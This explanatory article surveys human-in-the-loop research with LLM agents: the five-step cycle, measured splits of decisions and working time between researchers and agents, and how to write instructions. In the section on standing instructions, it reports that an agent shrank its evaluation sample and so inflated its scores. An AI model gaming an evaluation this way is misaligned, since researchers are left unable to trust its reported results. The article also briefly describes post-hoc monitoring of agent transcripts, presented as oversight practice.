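# Human-in-the-loop research with LLM agents: the instruct, execute, present, evaluate, redirect cycle

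## The five-step cycle and where the idea comes from

In human-in-the-loop research with LLM agents, a researcher gives an instruction in ordinary language, a program that runs on a large language model (LLM) carries it out over many steps, and the researcher reads the results and decides what to do next. Researchers hand over literature searches, programming, data analysis and drafting, but choose the question and judge the results themselves. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes the practice in detail and splits it into five repeating steps.

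An LLM on its own produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the harness, lets it act. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is anything the model can call on, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a file editor. On each pass, the model requests an action, the harness executes it, and the result is added to the model's input to inform the next request. The goal determines when the loop stops, and the record of earlier steps serves as short-term memory.

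Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same mechanism from the user's side in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). A chatbot answers and waits, whereas an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. The agent's loop therefore sits inside a larger one that passes through a person every time, though the inner loop can run hundreds of times with nobody watching. Anthropic lists four components of an agent: the model, the harness with its instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment, meaning the product the agent runs in and the files and systems it can reach.

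### The five steps

Feng and Liu define the outer loop like this:

1. Instruct: the researcher states in natural language a question to investigate, a task to do, or a criticism of earlier output.
2. Execute: the agent, or a team of agents, plans the task and carries it out, calling tools, consulting its memory and producing intermediate files.
3. Present: the agent returns text, code, data or figures, or a summary of what it did.
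4. Evaluate: the researcher checks whether the output is correct, relevant and good enough.
5. Redirect: the researcher accepts the output and moves on, asks for a revision, or changes direction.

Feng and Liu call the loop "deliberately asymmetric" because the researcher's effort goes mostly into instructing, evaluating and redirecting, while the agent does most of the executing and presenting. This is partly a description and partly a recommendation. Their perspective article bases the framework on observed practice and argument. They did not test it, but they propose an experiment for others to run, which would compare matched research tasks under four conditions: no LLM, single questions to an LLM, the five-step cycle, and a fully automated pipeline. Blinded reviewers would score quality, and the experiment would also count factual errors. Measurements of how decisions actually divide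 between researcher and agent therefore come from other work.

A cycle can take hours, as in Feng and Liu's main example, or less than a minute. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lasts about 45 seconds. A turn is one human instruction and everything the agent does before the next one.

### One example, step by step

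In that example, a researcher tells a group of agents to survey the recent literature on parameter-efficient fine-tuning, pick the three most promising approaches, reimplement them on the lab's internal benchmark and compare the results in a table.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and large models have billions of them. Parameter-efficient methods adjust only a small fraction. The best known is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$ frozen and learns a correction to it, so that the model uses

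$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and $r$ is small. Training then adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. For a square matrix with $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 8$, that is 65,536 instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because this one belongs to the lab, the agents cannot copy scores from published papers and have to run the methods themselves.

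Feng and Liu only outline what follows, so the details here are illustrative. The instruction specifies the topic, the number of methods, the benchmark and the form of the result, but not what "promising" means or how much computing time each method should get. During execution the agents search for papers, choose LoRA and two of its variants, write the code, repair it when it crashes, train the models and score them. They then present a table with three rows and a paragraph that names one of the variants as the winner.

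The table is hard to evaluate because it may record every run accurately and still rank the methods wrongly. The results depend on the learning rate, the size of the step by which training changes the parameters at each update. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods under one protocol and concluded that "improper learning rates give a false sense of LoRA advancements". With proper tuning, plain LoRA frequently matched or beat its successors. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that some variants need learning rates about 10 to 1000 times larger than LoRA's to perform comparably, so comparing methods at a single shared rate is unfair. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, LoRA's average score rose 24 points, from 55.23 at the lowest learning rate tried to 79.66 at a rate of 0.0001. The only variant that clearly beat LoRA peaked at 81.37, less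 than two points higher.

A researcher who knows this will ask which learning rates the agents tried for each method, while one who doesn't will probably accept the table. If the agents used one rate for all three methods, the researcher can simply tell them to search a range of rates separately for each method, rerun the comparison, and report the ranges. This redirection is also the instruction that starts the second cycle.

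### What counts as working this way

Plenty of research use of LLMs falls outside the definition. Feng and Liu set three conditions, and all of them must hold.

- The researcher delegates a goal that takes several actions to reach.
- The agent works autonomously between checkpoints, the points at which the researcher inspects the work before it continues.
- The instruction in natural language remains the main specification, and the agent works out the concrete operations from it.

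Feng and Liu's counterexample is a researcher who asks ChatGPT to rephrase a paragraph and pastes the result into a manuscript. This is a single transformation with no intermediate steps, so it fails the condition on delegation and counts as ordinary tool assistance. The same is true of a project in which the researcher must first write a formal script or pipeline, even if a model helps to write it. Feng and Liu acknowledge a continuum between the extremes, which includes, for instance, an agent that drafts a related-work section and finds the citations itself.

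The condition on autonomy has an odd consequence. Claude Code's default settings, as Anthropic described them in February 2026, required the user to approve each action. On a strict reading, a beginner who keeps the default has only what Feng and Liu call a "typing aid", while a colleague who gives the same instruction with the approval prompts turned off meets the condition.

Feng and Liu favour letting an agent run only for short stretches before someone checks its work. They cite a finding that GPT-4 produced executable plans only around 12% of the time on standard planning problems. That result dates from 2023 and concerns a model several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how long a current agent can safely run. Their other argument for checkpoints holds up better. Errors compound, so an uncaught flaw in the experimental set-up spoils every result that depends on it.

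### From cycles to a project

Feng and Liu write that, over weeks or months, the small cycles often form five phases. In ideation, the researcher picks the question. Agents then survey the literature (exploration), implement and run experiments (experimentation), and compile the findings into draft text, tables and figures (synthesis). In refinement, the researcher takes the work back and verifies every claim. Researchers often return to an earlier phase, as when the learning-rate problem sends the fine-tuning project back from synthesis to experimentation. Throughout, Feng and Liu write, the human should control the entry to and exit from each phase.

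Feng and Liu's own example does not fully fit that rule. The single instruction about fine-tuning covers exploration, experimentation and some synthesis, since it ends in a table. The agents also decide which three methods are the most promising, a judgement about what deserves attention that Feng and Liu elsewhere reserve for the researcher. The researcher keeps control of that judgement only by stopping the agents after the survey and looking at the shortlist. Feng and Liu list a checkpoint there, along with others after implementation, after the results and after drafting. So the asymmetry depends a good deal on where the researcher puts the checkpoints, and writing the instruction is not enough to secure it.

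### Vibe coding

The name "vibe researching" adapts "vibe coding", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in a post in February 2025. *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the post in full. Karpathy describes talking to a coding assistant, always pressing "Accept All", and no longer reading the diffs, which show the changed lines. He gives error messages back to the model without comment. If the model cannot fix a bug, he works around it or asks for random changes until the bug goes away. He thought this was not too bad for "throwaway weekend projects".

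Feng and Liu adopt the division of labour in which a person states an intention, delegates the work and steers by the result. They reject "accept all" because a false research claim can mislead a whole field, while a buggy prototype only wastes an afternoon. Failures are also harder to see in research. Karpathy's method works as well as it does because a broken web page usually looks broken, but code with badly chosen learning rates still runs without errors and produces a comparison table that looks just like a good one. Somebody therefore has to read the work, and Feng and Liu argue that reading it properly can take nearly as much thought as doing it.

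The name "vibe researching" doesn't quite fit Willison's definition of "vibe coding", which covers only software that people build without reviewing the code. He holds that a developer who reviews the code, tests it and can explain it is simply developing software. Feng and Liu require review, so their method would not qualify as "vibe" work by that standard. They use the word more loosely, to mean steering by a general sense of where the project is heading, without control over each line. They credit Zhang with using the term before them. Zhang applied it to social science and asked which of that field's tasks can be reduced to explicit steps.

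### Between tools and autonomous research

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation from May 2026, offers a five-level scale on which to place the cycle.

| Level | Who directs | Who executes | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, human only | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher |
| L1, human-led, AI-assisted | Researcher | Researcher, with AI help on bounded tasks such as search or drafting | Researcher |
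| L2, human-verified, AI-executed | Researcher | AI, for substantial parts of the work | Researcher |
| L3, AI-led, human-assisted | AI, under human supervision | AI | AI routinely; people handle exceptions |
| L4, AI-autonomous | AI | AI | AI, subject to institutional oversight and audit |

The survey calls both L1 and L2 "Vibe Research". Feng and Liu define the term more narrowly, with conditions that exclude most L1 work. The five-step cycle corresponds to L2.

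The two works disagree about The AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Feng and Liu class it as autonomous research and list its human role as "None". The survey *AutoResearch AI* puts it at L2, because people must still judge whether its results are valid, novel and reproducible before anyone can use them. The ratings differ because Feng and Liu consider who orchestrates the steps, while the survey considers who has to verify the outcome. The survey reserves L3 for systems whose output is credible without routine human checking. In May 2026, it described existing end-to-end pipelines as pushing towards L3, but considered none of them a mature example.

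Some projects already fall between human-in-the-loop and autonomous research. In Karpathy's later AutoResearch project, a person sets up a training pipeline and writes instructions, an agent changes the code and runs experiments overnight, and the person reviews the outcome. This process still includes all five steps, with one cycle per night.

### Plan, do, check, act

Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, describe nearly the same cycle using plan–do–check–act, an old formula from quality management. They begin with a lead researcher and a team of human assistants. The lead frames the problem and sets the criteria (plan), the team does the work (do), and the lead examines the procedures, evidence and claims (check), then accepts, corrects, repeats, redirects or abandons the work (act). They then replace some or all of the assistants with LLMs. The human lead still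 plans, checks and acts, but either humans or machines may do the work.

They put the resulting duty into a formula. For a candidate claim $g$,

$$P(g) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; V(g) = 1 \ \text{and}\ R(g) \neq \varnothing.$$

Here $P(g) = 1$ means that the researchers present the claim as scientifically warranted, $V(g) = 1$ means that they have completed the required checking, and $R(g)$ is the set of people who take responsibility for the claim. $O(g)$ runs from 0 for purely human execution to 1 for execution by LLMs alone, and the condition applies whatever its value. Researchers may therefore present a claim that an LLM produced from start to finish if they have checked it, judge it well supported and take responsibility for it, but they may not present an unchecked claim, even one they produced themselves. $V(g) = 1$ means only that the checking was done, so the claim may still be false.

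This is an ethical rule about what researchers should keep, and Stoyanov and Ilieva give no data on what researchers keep in practice. Their version also has no separate presentation step, although the researcher can check only what the agent's output shows.

### Human in the loop, or AI in the loop

"Human-in-the-loop" usually refers to any system with a person somewhere in the process. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) argues that this label obscures the difference between two arrangements, which the paper distinguishes by who has the authority to decide. A video recommender that takes corrections from people is human-in-the-loop in the paper's narrow sense, because the system chooses what to show and the corrections are one input among others. In the paper's example of AI-in-the-loop, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's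 knee injury and an AI system warns about the diabetes. The physician then either changes the prescription or explains that the acute pain comes first. The physician makes the decision, and the treatment would go ahead without the AI.

Feng and Liu place their cycle in the AI-in-the-loop group because the researcher sets the agenda and the agents support it. This seems right if the test is who has authority over the project, but other features suggest human-in-the-loop. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) associates AI-in-the-loop with continuous human involvement and an AI that only assists, and human-in-the-loop with an AI that acts and a person who steps in selectively. Agents that work for hours between checkpoints fit the second description better. Cheng and Cheng call the boundary "increasingly dynamic" because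 authority over decisions begins to shift towards agents once they can act on their own. Natarajan and colleagues themselves remark that current foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's agents, fit the human-in-the-loop arrangement more easily.

Natarajan and colleagues reconcile these observations by suggesting that the two arrangements usually nest. The AI is in charge of a well-defined subtask, with a person correcting it, while the person is in charge of the larger, open-ended problem. In the fine-tuning project, the agents run the debugging and training, and the researcher runs the comparison. Natarajan and colleagues also argue that an evaluation has to include the person when a person decides, though test-set accuracy may be a fair summary of a system that decides for itself. An agent's benchmark score alone doesn't show whether the researcher would have noticed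 the learning rates.

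## How decisions and labour are split between researcher and agent

Feng and Liu's word "asymmetric" can refer to who decides, who acts, whose working time the project uses, or who is responsible for the result. In the fine-tuning project, the researcher decides to compare three methods and types one instruction. The agents then make hundreds of searches, edits and test runs, perhaps overnight. If the published ranking is wrong, the researcher has to correct it, even though an agent chose the learning rates.

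Anthropic and OpenAI have measured how their agents and users split decisions, actions and working time, and the ratio is different for each. There is no comparable figure for responsibility, because usage logs don't record it.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, held by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

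The user's share of all decisions depends on the mix. In a session with $p$ planning decisions and $e$ execution decisions, a user with these average shares makes a fraction

$$\frac{0.7p + 0.2e}{p + e}$$

of the total. That is 45% if there are equally many of each, and 30% if there are four execution decisions for every planning decision. So a person can make a minority of the decisions in a session and still make most of those about its direction.

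The count gives every decision the same weight, which is a problem for research. A learning rate is set in a line of code, so choosing one would probably count as an execution decision, but it can determine which method wins the comparison. The layout of the results table is part of "what counts as done", but it hardly matters. A researcher who leaves 80% of the execution decisions to the agent may therefore have handed over some that determine the finding. The agent also makes about 30% of the planning decisions.

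Attributing decisions is harder than the two percentages make it look. Often the agent proposes a plan and the user replies "go ahead". One could credit that decision to the agent, which thought of it, or to the user, who could have refused. A user who approves plans without reading them can leave nearly the same transcript as one who studies each plan.

### Who performs the actions

A typical session in the same study has about four turns. Claude takes around ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100, as it reads files, edits code and runs commands.

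Users who decide how the work is done still leave the agent to do it. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Claude also writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, so four instructions yield about 9,600 words. Reading them takes about 40 minutes at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for prose. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages and few users read every word. But code takes longer to read than prose, and the 40 minutes do not include rerunning an analysis or looking up a reference. The agent's large share of the actions thus creates work for the researcher, who can avoid it only by skipping some of the output or finding another way to check it.

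### What expertise changes

The more a user knows about the task, the more the agent does per instruction. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale, using three signals: how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and which of the two usually corrected the other. The rating is for expertise in the task, not the person's job. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

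In typical novice sessions, one prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Much of this gap seems to reflect what experts work on. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more words, compared with raw differences of 140% and more than 400%.

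If expert sessions also have four turns, the people best able to judge the output have the most of it to read. An expert session would produce 12,800 words, which take 53 minutes to read, compared with ten minutes for a novice session.

Sessions with expert users also succeed more often, though most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate users. Anthropic compared sessions that had the same kind of work, task value, month, subject and broad type of user.

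| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, after the session hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, after the session hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

"Trouble" means verifiable evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or a dissatisfied user. Among sessions with trouble, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. This part of the study is closest to the redirect step, because the person has to work out what went wrong and steer the agent back. Anthropic takes the result as a sign that part of the value of expertise lies in steering.

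Knowing the subject also seems to matter more than knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. That is encouraging for a biologist or historian who wants to direct an agent through a data analysis.

One weakness in the case is the definition of verified success. A model must judge from the transcript that the user achieved the goal, and there must be at least one hard signal, such as a passing test suite, a saved code change that matches the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. The flawed fine-tuning comparison could meet this standard if the model judged it successful and the researcher confirmed it. The measure shows that people finished what they set out to do, but it is weak evidence that a scientific conclusion was right.

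The ratings of expertise and success also come from the same transcripts. When a session goes smoothly, Claude has less reason to correct the user, so the user may look more expert. Anthropic's controls compare similar tasks, but they can't remove this overlap. The association between expertise and success is probably real, because it is large and appears consistently, but its exact size is uncertain.

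### Whose working time

The best figures on working time come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), which compares how long agents run with how long the company's own research staff work. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

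An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays per eight-hour human day equal 24.8 agent-hours. This total adds up the hours of agents running in parallel, including subagents started by other agents. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but OpenAI measured running time, not output. The figure does not show that agents did three quarters of the research, because an agent that watches a training run overnight can add many hours while contributing a single line of text.

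The number has since grown. OpenAI published a follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the report puts average running time in October at 5.7 agent-workdays (45.6 hours) per researcher per day. Over two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents working in parallel at the busiest moment of an average day.

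These ratios limit how closely anyone can supervise agents. A researcher who spent all day reviewing their work would have had about 19 minutes for each agent-hour in August and 10 to 11 minutes in October. In practice, researchers have less time for review because they also have to think, meet and write instructions.

Few research groups could copy this ratio at present. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, or $48,000 over 20 working days, up from a little over $600 a day in mid-August. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

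### How often people step in

An agent's running time doesn't show how much of the work it does without help. To measure this, OpenAI used a classifier, itself an agent, to judge whether delegated tasks had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. People therefore often contributed to the success of long tasks after giving the initial instruction.

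The November figures give the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The Rundown AI reports that from March to October this share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Better models explain some of the increase, but OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, which would raise the success rate even without better models.

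The kind of task affects agents' success more than its length does. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but Udinmwen reports that they failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which concern the software that runs a finished model for its users. The gap in success rates is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two bands of length. The comparison is loose because tasks of different kinds also differ in length, but the kind of task is probably a better guide to how closely a researcher needs to watch an agent than an estimate of the task's hours.

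Planning appears to have stayed mostly with people. OpenAI sorted agents' output using a list of AI research tasks from the research group Epoch AI, which has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Every category of agent work grew between January and August, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

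This result is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI counted tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. "Drop the second method and rerun the others" takes about ten tokens and may change the whole project, while the script that follows takes thousands. Agents could therefore make a fair number of planning decisions without producing much planning text. Anthropic counted decisions regardless of length and found that the agent made about 30% of the planning decisions in Claude Code, which is compatible with OpenAI's result.

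In interviews for the November report, as summarised by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. This evidence comes from a few people talking about two models, but it suggests that the human share of planning could shrink as well.

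### Work that Claude "leads"

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This sounds like a direct measure of the split between researcher and agent.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and arranged them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model then assigned each task a level from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, "AI leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people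 only supervise. The Rundown AI reports that the index weights tasks by human working time.

More than 90% of the measured work was at "AI collaborates" or higher, and none reached AL5. Subtracting the 26% above "AI collaborates" leaves roughly two thirds at that level.

"Leads" is slightly misleading here. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains the shift from collaborating to leading as one in which AI makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But the definition of AL4 requires only that the AI does most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, which fits the five-step cycle. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude did nearly all the labour of diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer to make the final decision on whether to deploy the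 fix.

The share of tasks at AL4 jumped from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the human contribution may have fallen by much less than a quarter. A task counts only once it reaches AL4, so a modest improvement across many similar tasks can push a large number of them over the threshold at the same time.

### Responsibility and oversight

Under Stoyanov and Ilieva's rule, people are responsible for a claim regardless of how much of the work a machine did. OpenAI similarly says that people in its own organisation still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

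People can be responsible for far more agent work than they review, though. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. A person therefore reads about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts, and the rest get only automatic checks. This monitoring covers the agents' conduct rather than the soundness of their research, but it gives an idea of the scale.

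### How far the figures carry over to research

Most of the sessions behind the 70% and 20% figures are not research. Anthropic classed 56% of them as writing, fixing or testing code, 17% as operating software, 14% as planning and exploring, and 13% as data analysis and written documents. The combined share of those last two roughly doubled over the seven months, to about 20% by April. The study also excludes non-interactive use, in which programs run the agent without a person typing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal figures do cover research, but only AI research, where much of the work is programming and a test often gives an answer within hours. People may well keep a larger share of the execution decisions in fields where the evidence is interviews or an archive.

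The classifiers are another weak point. More than 90% of the sessions that Anthropic's model labelled as creating or modifying code had code changes in the automatic records. That supports the labels for type of work, but the records can't show whose idea a change was. Anthropic's classifiers also agreed with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, but a majority could be little more than half, and both could make the same mistake. Anthropic notes that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

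Both companies that publish these numbers sell the agents they measure, and outsiders have had only partial access. The evaluation group METR had far more access than the public gets when it examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could share its highest-level conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to monitor measurements such as the share of work that Claude leads.

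## Instruct: what the researcher specifies and what is left open

An instruction has to specify the question, the constraints, the measure of success, what people have already tried, when to stop and the form of the result. The fine-tuning instruction from the first section specifies only some of these.

| Element | Original instruction | A fuller instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Compare the three most promising methods | Does any method beat plain LoRA once each has been tuned? |
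| Constraints | Use the lab's benchmark | Same computing budget for each method; choose learning rates without looking at test scores |
| Measure of success | None | A gain larger than the variation between repeated runs |
| Already tried | None | Earlier LoRA results, with the code |
| Stopping condition | When the table is full | When each method's best learning rate lies inside the range searched, or the budget runs out |
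| Form of the result | A table | A table with averages, variation, ranges searched and failed runs |

In *The Agentic Researcher*, a guide to using coding agents in mathematics and machine learning, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) ask researchers for a similar plan before a long run. The plan covers goals, metrics, constraints, earlier attempts and promising directions. They also found it especially useful to give the agent a working codebase and a write-up of the problem.

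An instruction can be too detailed. In one of their projects, the researchers had a faulty method for pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. They told an agent to find out why the method failed, repair or replace it, and beat a set of existing methods with 60% of the weights removed. This specified the measure and the methods to beat but let the agent choose its own approach. The agent concluded that the method was beyond repair and proposed a ten-line correction to apply after pruning, which lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by 18–50% across five model sizes. An instruction that only allowed repairs would have ruled out that result.

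### A vague request and a precise one

Feng and Liu contrast "analyze this data", which tends to produce generic results, with a request for a two-sided t-test. In the second request, the researcher names the two groups and the metric, asks for the p-value and effect size, and tells the agent to flag anything below the significance threshold. A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the variation in the data. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups had the same average.

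Given only the vague request, an agent has to decide at least the following, and it may not mention any of it:

- which outcome to study and which groups to compare
- which records to drop, and how to treat missing values and outliers
- whether to transform the data or adjust for other variables
- which statistical test to run
- how many comparisons to try, and which of them to report

The precise request settles the outcome, the groups and most of the test. It still doesn't give the threshold, or tell the agent whether to assume that both groups vary equally. Student's t-test makes that assumption and Welch's does not:

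$$t_{\text{Student}} = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s_p\sqrt{1/n_A + 1/n_B}}, \qquad t_{\text{Welch}} = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average, $s$ its standard deviation, $n$ its size, and $s_p$ the standard deviation pooled over both groups. Suppose group A has $n = 10$ and $s = 10$, group B has $n = 40$ and $s = 4$, and their averages differ by 5. Student's test gives $t = 2.51$ and a p-value of about 0.02, while Welch's gives $t = 1.55$ and a p-value of about 0.15. Both are two-sided t-tests of A against B on metric X, but only the Student's result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

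Together, choices like this can affect a study's conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts with different models and personas (assigned methodological outlooks) reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that the results varied about as much as those of human teams in similar studies. An independent AI reviewer judged 86% of the analyses methodologically sound, so incompetence does not explain the spread. About a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the analyses fell outside a prepared list of analytic choices, and in one example a decision missing from the list shifted the conclusion. A researcher therefore can't expect to specify every choice in advance. It is more realistic to fix the ones known to matter and tell the agent to list the others as it makes them.

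### Missing goals and missing constraints

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when part of an instruction is unclear in *AM-Bench*. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks with checkable outcomes, such as setting directory permissions. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context (inputs, sources and working environment) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

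| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is partly due to the experiment's design, because the scoring enforced rules the agents had never seen. The experiment also overstates the damage from unclear goals. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to wait for an answer was scored as unfinished.

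An agent that isn't given a goal usually leaves the work visibly unfinished, but leaving out the constraints doesn't change how often it finishes. Huang and colleagues advise users to state the permitted operations and data access first, then the required result, then the inputs.

### Standing instructions

Some constraints apply to every task in a project, and an agent can lose them between sessions or when a long conversation gets compressed. Standing instructions avoid this by keeping these constraints in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session.

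Zimmer and colleagues build their method around such a file, INSTRUCTIONS.md, which contains general rules of good practice and a section for the current project. The researcher supplies the question, the tools and data, and any earlier work, and the agent asks about scope, constraints and metrics. After reading the project's files, the agent writes the project section itself, drafts a plan and creates two more files, a running report and TODO.md, which lists open questions, unverified claims and postponed work. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent starts working alone. Since the agent writes part of its own standing instructions, the researcher has good reason to read that part before approving the plan.

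The ten general rules all respond to failures that the group had seen. Their wording is meant to be checkable: "be rigorous" didn't qualify, but "change exactly one variable per experiment" did. That rule stops the agent from adding a new idea to a successful change, after which nobody can tell which of the two helped. Several others matter for the design of an experiment:

- *Leave the evaluation alone.* An agent had reduced the number of evaluation samples to save time, which happened to improve its scores and gave it an unfair advantage over the baselines.
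- *Evaluate in stages.* The agent first checks that the code runs, then looks for a signal on a small subset, and only then runs the full evaluation. It may not draw conclusions from the small runs.
- *Treat a crash as a bug.* An agent that ran out of memory had concluded that a method "doesn't scale", when the cause was one unnecessary matrix.
- *Work out the best possible result first.* In the pruning project, the correction achieved 92% of the improvement that was theoretically available, which was a good reason to stop looking for a better one.
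- *Record everything.* Each experiment, including the failures, gets a section with its goal, hypothesis, method, implementation, results, analysis and next steps.

In the longest reported session, an agent worked for over 20 hours on Muon, an algorithm for training language models, and documented more than 40 experiments. The best version lowered perplexity by about 5%. Because the agent had tested its changes separately, the researchers could attribute about 3 points to a new normalisation step and 2 to weight decay, a standard technique that the original code had left out. In another project, the agent checked a proof numerically before using it, because of the rule about verifying claims, and found an inequality that pointed the wrong way.

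These cases make it plausible that the rules help, but the people who wrote the rules chose all six projects and did not run matched projects without the rules. They also describe where the method fails. With a thin plan, an agent can pursue an unproductive direction for too long. Compressing a long session loses details, so the agent may retry approaches that have already failed. The agent can't guarantee that an idea is new, and people still have to check its proofs and citations.

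A good general rule, such as changing one variable at a time, can also be wrong for a particular project. Switching from LoRA to a variant while keeping the learning rate fixed follows that rule but produces the unfair comparison described in the first section. The researcher has to specify that each method should be tuned separately.

### Planning together before execution

The researcher can also let the agent draft a plan that fills in some of the specification, then correct it. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024; a different Feng from the co-author of the vibe researching article) presents an early system of this kind. A researcher highlights a question in a project document, and the agent proposes several plans. The researcher picks one, edits it by rewriting, adding or deleting steps, and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. If an edit makes later steps irrelevant, the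 system offers replacements. The agent then works through its own steps and waits at each one assigned to the researcher.

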